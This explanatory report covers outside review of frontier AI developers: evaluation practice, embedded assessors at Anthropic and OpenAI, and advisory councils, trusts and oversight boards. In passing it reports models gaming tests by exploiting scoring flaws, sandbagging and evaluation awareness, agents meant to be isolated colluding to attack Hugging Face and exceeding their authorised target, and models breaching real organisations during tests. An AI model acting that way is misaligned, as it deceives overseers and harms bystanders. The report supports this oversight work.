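OpenAI wants each evaluation report to state what kind of claim the test supports. Evaluators may want to know whether a model has a capability, whether its safeguards withstand an attack, or how it compares with another model. The claim determines how they should test the model, and especially which harness they should use. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, its memory and its chances to retry. To compare two models fairly, evaluators should use the same harness, or the same fixed set of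 harnesses, for both. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the harness that brings out its best performance, because a weaker one could lead them to declare a dangerous model harmless.

Test results also depend on how much computing the evaluator uses. In a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute, performance improved by up to 59% when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe the result in such cases as a lower bound.

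Evaluators should also check whether a score is genuine. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. People who reviewed the model's work then found that it had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

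A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it understand that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that its alignment was being tested. This makes the correct answers less reassuring, and Apollo could discover the problem only because OpenAI had given it access to the reasoning.

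METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, with a summary published on 26 June 2026. METR did not consider the time-horizon figures it obtained that month robust. The evaluation did not prevent the release. METR could not have used the test that later showed the model going beyond its authorised target, because OpenAI built that test only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### The inquiry after the attack on Hugging Face

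After the attack, METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done and why. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and on 26 August METR published its findings, so the investigators had at most 37 days to gain access, study the records and write. On 28 July METR had already published a general account of what such an investigation should find out, what access it might need and how investigators should share the results.

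METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. If so, better protection of the answers would have done little to stop them.

The inquiry examined the agents' behaviour, so it does little to explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. An auditor of the company's practices would have wanted to interview those staff and read their messages to one another. The inquiry also could not influence a release decision, because OpenAI had never planned to release the main model. It was useful for showing what OpenAI and other developers could change before their next tests.

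### What outside review costs

Outside review takes up the developer's staff time. During the sabotage review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to answer more than two dozen questions from METR. Staff also have to set up secure access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the few employees who know how to do this may be busy with other work. They suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms so that the parties don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

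A long review can also fall behind the company's products. METR's autumn review of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during it. METR evaluated that model separately. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with reviews after major changes, such as a new release. The periodic assessments would put less pressure on launch dates, and the reviews at release could catch a defect specific to one model.

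Outside testing also risks leaks. Evaluators may receive a version of the model that never refuses a request, or learn exactly how to get past its filters, and either would be useful to a criminal. Those who work for several developers may also accidentally carry technical knowledge from one to another. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models only, and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these dangers with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and reading rooms on the company's premises.

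Cybersecurity tests can harm bystanders as well. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and it later halted external cyber evaluations.

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by relying on donations and refusing payment for its work. But according to KSL, AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for its own research. A developer that disliked a review could presumably provide less of either. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes wider concern among researchers that the leading developers influence reviews by controlling access and publication.

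### What reviewers want beyond OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's playbook is mostly about making measurements valid, and its advice on this is sound. OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models for dangerous capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding tool, which makes sense because real users will have that tool too. OpenAI also says it shares guidance on getting the best performance from its models. Evaluators who follow this guidance still have to trust that it is complete, because the developer knows more about the model than they do and may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities.

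The playbook does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, the reason OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra four months later. It also does not say how many days evaluators should have, whether they may publish without permission, or who should pay them.

Brundage and colleagues ask for more on most of these points. They want auditors to choose their own measures and to have access to staff, internal records and the model's internals where the audit requires it. Auditors should disclose their financial ties to the company, and standard terms should stop companies from shopping around for a sympathetic auditor. People who move between a developer and an auditor should have to wait before starting the new job. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public could read a redacted version, while the board, the executives and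 in some cases a regulator would receive the full report. This last proposal might have helped with METR's autumn findings, because a regulator could have read the evidence that Anthropic did not want its rivals to see.

METR wants developers to review its drafts only for redactions, with no general right of veto. In October, Anthropic agreed to this for six METR employees, to whom it gave access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic also limited the subjects it could redact.

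Even when outside testers have the right to publish their findings, the company still decides whether to launch. The playbook contains no promise that OpenAI will delay a release after a bad result, or explain in writing why it went ahead.

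## Outside evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator belongs to a separate organisation but works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to its internal systems. The evaluator can look at material that nobody prepared for an outsider, while a reviewer who receives a finished model or report can examine only what the developer hands over.

Until recently, outside testers often received only a model's final checkpoint, the copy saved at the end of training, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, citing the dangers of internal use and the chance that a model will recognise a test. It also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to an alert, which testers can't discover by questioning the model.

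Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the attack on Hugging Face, which no pre-launch test could have prevented, supports its argument.

### Amodei's proposal and Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach a similar understanding with authoritarian states.

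Under this proposal, the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. The later steps depend on this work because a developer that agrees to slow down will want to know that its rivals are doing the same, and someone inside each company must be able to confirm it. Evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", Amodei wrote in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other developers.

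Sam Altman replied that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

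The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

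By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as the precedent, where regulators station examiners inside some of the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, relays Anthropic's later explanation that a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outside observer, so regulators put people inside to notice dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. By the same reasoning, a developer knows more about its models than anyone outside.

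Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that an examiner has a regulator's powers behind him. A bank can't refuse the examiner, choose a friendlier one, or withhold a document because it contains a trade secret. If he finds that the bank is taking reckless risks, the regulator can order it to stop, fine it, or restrict its business. Anthropic, by contrast, can launch a model even if METR's staff conclude that it should not.

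The lack of enforcement also makes publication more important for evaluators than for bank examiners. Examiners normally keep their findings confidential, since the regulator can act on them without making them public, and bad news about a bank could start a run on it. Embedded evaluators can try to persuade the developer privately, but if that fails, their main way to pressure it is to tell the public.

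The two arrangements also differ in scale. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of Anthropic's programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, whose members rotate. Rotation helps because people who share an office for years with those they assess may come to see problems the same way. Krell expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, since they receive as many as an employee does. He still preferred Anthropic's arrangement to having none.

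### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
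- In the third, evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR was the only organisation in this tier when Anthropic announced it.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic.

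The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, although it says it will generally try to share architectural details when they are important to an assessment. The team also cannot share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

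Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can only require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in the original agreement. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. Readers then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the passage, as they did in the autumn dispute over the August risk report. Still, the possibility of a public complaint gives Anthropic a reason to limit its redactions.

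The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

METR's autumn review of Anthropic came out two weeks after the announcement, but METR began it in August, so the review is weak evidence of what an embedded team can find.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI presented its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the US government. It calls the outside evaluators "assessors" and gave each of the four organisations a separate task.

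| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Find out whether models try to undermine safeguards and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
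| Transluce (six weeks) | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | A public assessment, without results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and find faults by analysing the model's internal computations | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

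Apollo's task is the most ambitious. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. thezvi quotes the four claims it will test:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
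4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records is reassuring only if the monitors could have recognised one. A single clear attempt in the records would refute the third claim.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will work on site to examine OpenAI's tests rather than its models. They will assess how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. If the tests miss these behaviours, a good result is of little use to the people deciding whether to release a model.

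METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the attack on Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

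The assessors will have far more time than the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site, or at most 18 working days. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them.

The extra time could make a big difference. The investigators of the attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

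If the assessors began in mid-November, Transluce will finish its six weeks around the end of the year, and Apollo will finish its four months in March 2027.

### The gap between the pledge and the programme

The critics objected that OpenAI had promised employee-like access and was offering something much more limited. Few objected to the tasks themselves. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. These are presumably Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI promised both conversations with researchers.

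Apollo's staff can freely discuss their work only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had wanted to warn an assessor, they could have done so only with the company's knowledge. Assessors without access to Slack would also miss any messages there about whether to stop a test.

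OpenAI has some control over the assessors as well. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. It can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine cites Apollo's own announcement for the limits on what Apollo may see.

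The four assessors have narrow tasks. As thezvi points out, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the job Amodei had put first.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing assessors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, "nobody had a good answer".

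These three had seen OpenAI's work with outsiders first-hand, though losing their jobs may have made them judge the company more harshly. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for their questions.

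OpenAI's plan falls short of the standard its chief executive set in September, and a month before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had shown that a developer could come much closer. The word "towards" in Apollo's title fairly describes what OpenAI has agreed to so far. Still, the industry has no agreed standard, and a small pilot is a sensible way to find out what works. Limits on access also protect real secrets, especially when METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

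### Whether an evaluator can see a release decision

An evaluator who wants to know how a developer decides on a release has to see which test results reached the decision-makers, what the advisers recommended, and why the executives accepted or rejected the advice. The evaluator can't learn any of this from access to the model alone.

At Anthropic, METR probably sees much of the evidence, because its access resembles that of the teams that prepare risk assessments. METR may also publish its views on the company's practices, which could include how the company reached a decision. But a risk team's access does not necessarily extend to executives' discussions. Legal privilege could hide part of the reasoning too, if executives ask their lawyers whether a launch would expose the company to lawsuits.

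OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which helps fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. They don't cover release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include more models, deeper access to the alignment tests and, as thezvi quotes OpenAI, information on "how evaluation results inform model release decisions".

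Eight weeks could be long enough to follow a real release decision. Between early September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and then launched GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra. A visit of that length during this period would have overlapped with at least one of them. Transluce could have compared the alignment results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 and asked whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both.

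Transluce might not have been able to tell the public the answer, because the terms of its first pilot bar it from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses, which include any model OpenAI decides not to release. If the same rule applied in 2027, readers couldn't compare the models OpenAI rejects with those it approves. The follow-on is also still only an intention, and being told how results inform decisions is different from watching a decision being made.

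### Four tests of independence

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who controls what it publishes, and who can end the arrangement.

Regulators assign examiners to banks, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this was a concern. A developer could pick an organisation that is competent but reluctant to criticise. Anthropic's choice of METR is not a clear example of this, because METR had already found fault with several of Anthropic's reports. OpenAI can also approve or reject individual team members, so it could accept a critical organisation but reject its most critical employee.

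Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement well. Its money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, not from developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

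Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is a harder case because its parent company, the consulting firm Accenture, has a lot to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Faculty may still do careful work.

Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also ambiguous. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which thezvi thinks looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but if OpenAI might still want to buy it, Goodfire has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

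Anthropic's outside evaluators differ in what they may publish. Suppose an Anthropic engineer tells an evaluator that staff skipped a required safety test before a launch. METR could publish this as a finding on the company's practices, and Anthropic could remove only details in the agreed categories. SecureBio, which is in Anthropic's first tier, would need permission to publish anything.

At OpenAI, Apollo could not publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a serious accusation. But readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Apollo has an important protection in that OpenAI may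 not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end after a few months, and OpenAI then decides whether to invite the evaluators back. An evaluator that hopes to return may soften its criticism. Amodei's proposal calls for permanent evaluators, which would reduce this pressure, but no law obliges Anthropic to keep METR. Anthropic has given up voluntary commitments before. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin pointed out that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not provide enough assurance about the risks.

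An evaluator can also leave. If METR withdrew and explained that Anthropic had denied it important records, its departure would embarrass Anthropic. METR would lose no fees, so it could threaten to leave more easily than an organisation that needed the contract.

Legislation could take the decision away from the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. Such a law could stop a developer from dismissing its evaluators. To give them authority close to a bank examiner's, it would also have to require a public agency to receive their findings and allow that agency to act on them.

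## Advisory councils, trusts and oversight boards

An embedded evaluator can report a defect, but somebody still has to decide whether it is serious enough to stop a launch. Some technology companies have set up standing bodies of outsiders to help with judgements of this kind. An advisory council gives its opinion, but the company decides. A trust that appoints some of the company's directors has more influence, although it doesn't make the company's decisions. An oversight board issues decisions that the company has agreed to follow.

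Suppose a developer has an advisory council, a trust and an oversight board, and all three object to a planned launch. The company can ignore the council. The trust can appeal to the directors it appointed, but the launch goes ahead unless they act. The oversight board can stop the launch if the company has given it power over launches, but no frontier developer is known to have done that.

### Design choices

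*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the choices a company has to make when it creates such a board, including whether the members should be employees. Employees can get information more easily, and an internal committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But management can dissolve an internal committee, and its members may suffer for opposing a profitable product. An outside board is more independent, and a contract can make its decisions binding. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to this, because it would reduce their power.

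The company can choose the body's first members itself or leave the choice to a separate formation committee. The body should preferably choose its own new members, because otherwise the company can gradually change the body's direction. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for a decision the company disliked.

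A company that pays the body directly each year can also put pressure on it by threatening to stop, so paying several years in advance through a trust is safer. The company also controls most of the information, and can withhold a document, send it late or bury the important page in a long report. Members can get to know employees and ask them directly, but Schuett and colleagues warn that whistleblowers may be too negative, just as managers may be too positive. Members therefore need to check several sources against one another.

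The body could also invite reports from whistleblowers. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face could have taken their warning to such a body, under a confidentiality agreement, without going to the press. Schuett and colleagues find this role very promising but think it could easily make things worse if the body handles a case badly.

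A board's voting rules can decide whether a model is released, even if no member's vote changes. Suppose a board has nine members, and five oppose a launch while four support it. The company may go ahead if blocking a launch requires a two-thirds majority, but it must wait if approval requires one.

Even a binding decision has limited force. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board cannot physically make the company obey, and that the worst legal consequence of disobedience is liability under the contract. If the penalty were $50 million and an early launch would earn $200 million, a company that cared only about money would launch and pay. The board can also publicize the disobedience, and its members can resign. Employees may threaten to leave, and shareholders may protest.

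For releases, Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could write the company's general release policy, review individual models, or commission outside tests. They see the board as an extra layer of protection, and warn that the company's own teams might check less carefully if they expected it to catch their mistakes.

### Councils that only advise

In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. According to Schuett and colleagues, two of the appointments were controversial and led employees to petition for those members' removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed it a week after announcing it.

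The council did not last long enough to show whether Google would have taken its advice. Its failure is evidence about how members should be chosen, and Schuett and colleagues conclude that a formation committee with enough time and expertise will often be the better choice. Such a committee could have asked employees about the candidates before Google announced them. It might still have appointed someone many employees disliked, since a council meant to represent a wide public will include people who disagree strongly.

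Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had a council that worked for three years. Its eleven members held two official meetings a year and published two annual reports. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for drones carrying Tasers in schools without consulting the council, and nine members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but effectively ended the council. Members who resign in protest lose their access to the company, so they can use this form of pressure only once.

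In October 2025, OpenAI created an eight-member council to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The members include specialists in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the council would advise on products, research and policy while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".

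The council's most serious known disagreement with OpenAI concerned Adult Mode, a planned setting that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI briefed the members in January 2026 and that they unanimously opposed the plan. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The members argued that Adult Mode could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks.

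OpenAI's age-detection system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. Around 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so the error could have given some 12 million of them access to Adult Mode. The Decoder reported that OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely but maintained that the feature was still coming.

The council's objections may not have caused the delay, because OpenAI also had a faulty age check, which would have been a good reason to wait even if the council had approved. The council's objection about dependency applies to adults too, so better age detection would not answer it. If OpenAI eventually launches Adult Mode with a reliable age check and no other changes, it will have overruled the council's remaining objections.

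OpenAI also consulted the council too late. Altman had already announced the feature on X, without telling his own staff, so the council was commenting on something the company had publicly promised. The public learned of the objection through a newspaper. A requirement that OpenAI publish its advisers' opinion and reply to it would have been a small burden and would not have given the advisers a veto.

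A council can be more useful when the company hasn't yet decided what to do. OpenAI consulted many of the experts informally about parental controls before it formed the council. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes the company's work with the council on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. These questions suit an advisory body because the company wants to make the product safer and needs to know how, whereas Adult Mode raised the question of whether to have the product at all.

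In 2025 OpenAI also set up a temporary commission, whose members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to advise on its nonprofit arm. The commission's recommendations were not binding, but OODA Loop's *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* noted that people might later use them to judge OpenAI, whether or not it adopted them. This is an advantage of publishing advice. The well-being council's opinion on Adult Mode was private, so outsiders could use it in this way only because it leaked.

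### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Its members came from the two companies, so it added a business partner's judgement to the developer's but included no independent outsiders. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

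An approval requirement is weak if the people who want to launch a model can do so without approval. The companies could have used technical controls to keep the model from Bing's users until the board recorded its approval. It also matters whether the rules count a small test as a release. The engineers may have considered the test an experiment, but members of the public were using the model.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

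Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors balance shareholders' profits against a public mission and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company did not consider this enough, because the law permits directors to put the public first in some decisions but gives them no reason to and does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, whose trustees (originally five) have no financial stake in the company.

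The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic says that existing trustees select new ones. It also announced that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the seven-member board when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined.

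Anthropic describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders, and doesn't mention a vote on releases. If the trustees thought a model due out in ten days was dangerous, they could tell the chief executive, and if he disagreed, they could try to persuade the directors. A majority of the directors might then order a delay. But directors elected by the Trust must use their own judgement rather than follow the trustees' instructions. Electing a more cautious director would probably take longer than ten days.

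The Trust's power over releases is therefore indirect and slow, but could be considerable. A chief executive who knows that outsiders have chosen most of the board has a reason to avoid launches those directors would find reckless. The Trust can also influence decisions over many launches by appointing directors who understand AI risk and will ask for the right evidence.

OpenAI's history shows how such power can fail. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit dismissed Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Schuett and colleagues had listed threats by employees among the things that could make a company listen to an ethics board, but OpenAI's staff used such a threat against the company's overseers. An article in Lawfare concluded that companies should protect their internal overseers as American law protects independent agencies, whose heads a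 president traditionally could not dismiss at will. This protection could not stop staff from leaving.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), by two members of Meta's Oversight Board, calls the Trust "genuinely innovative" but objects that its governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve terms of only one year, and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override it. The last objection is the most serious, because shareholders may be able to override the trustees on the decisions where they disagree most. Outsiders cannot judge how likely that is without reading the agreement.

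### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known body with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, deals with social media posts. In 2018 Meta, then called Facebook, faced privacy scandals and allegations that it had contributed to human rights abuses and electoral interference. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, recall that people did not trust the company to protect users' rights, yet it alone decided which posts billions of people could see. Meta launched the Board in 2019.

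Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the members. When Schuett and colleagues described the Board in 2023, it had 22 part-time members, reportedly on six-figure salaries, and an annual budget of $20 million. Meta appoints the trustees, so the Board is not wholly separate from the company, but Meta can't cut a member's pay immediately after a ruling it dislikes.

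The Board can order Meta to restore a post or take one down. It also makes wider recommendations, which Meta may reject but has to answer publicly. By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count.

For anyone designing a body to oversee releases, the 75% is the more useful figure, because it suggests that a company often acts on advice it could legally refuse. But it may overstate both the company's compliance and the board's influence, since a company can adopt only the easy parts of a recommendation, and a board that wants to be effective may avoid asking for things it expects the company to reject. The 200 decisions amount to a few dozen a year, on services where people post constantly, so the Board's direct effect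 is tiny. Its influence comes mainly from the rules that Meta draws from its rulings.

The Board's most famous case was Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. The Board ruled in May that Trump had used the authority of his office to support the attackers, but that Facebook should not have imposed an "indeterminate and standardless penalty", according to Tech Policy Press' *Taking Stock of Facebook vs. Trump*. The Board gave the company six months to sort out its policies and make a final decision about the account.

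The Oversight Board disappointed people who wanted a clear answer by returning the hardest question to Facebook, but it also forced the company to state a rule. A similar board could have asked OpenAI what standard it used when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later.

Newton, in *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, judged that few people were satisfied with Meta's Oversight Board five years after its creation. Some dissatisfaction was probably unavoidable, since every ruling on a contested post disappoints somebody. A larger limit is that Meta decided which questions to give the Board. It can reverse the removal of a post but cannot stop Meta from launching a product.

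### What the Board's members recommend to AI developers

Yoshino and Lemos think legislation is necessary but too slow to keep up with AI, so they want developers to create independent bodies in the meantime. They start with three components of effective oversight. The overseers have to be independent and come from many parts of the world. They need standards that the company can't change whenever it finds them inconvenient. The public has to see what the overseers decide, how they decide it and how the company responds.

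From these, they derive some minimum conditions. The company should not be able to take back the body's funding. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and lose their seats only for cause. The body should have a defined remit, a duty to act and published reasons for its decisions, and the company should reply publicly to its rulings and its advice alike. Meta's Board meets more of these conditions than Anthropic's Trust does, as the descriptions by Schuett and colleagues and by Yoshino and Lemos indicate:

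| | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| New members | A committee of the Board proposes them | Existing trustees select them |
| Term | Three years, renewable twice | One year |
| Binding power | Whether particular posts stay up | Election of some of the directors |
| Openness | Publishes its decisions and reasons | Keeps its governing agreement private |

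The comparison is a little unfair to the Trust, because the Trust has influence over the whole company, while the Board fully controls a small part of Meta's business. Yoshino and Lemos are also members of the Board and naturally think well of it, although they describe it as "far from perfect".

Their Board colleague Nossel (2026) draws on the same experience in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to consider what AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens. A developer would similarly have to give up some of its freedom before it had a valuable model ready to sell, because once it had one, it would be tempted to refuse.

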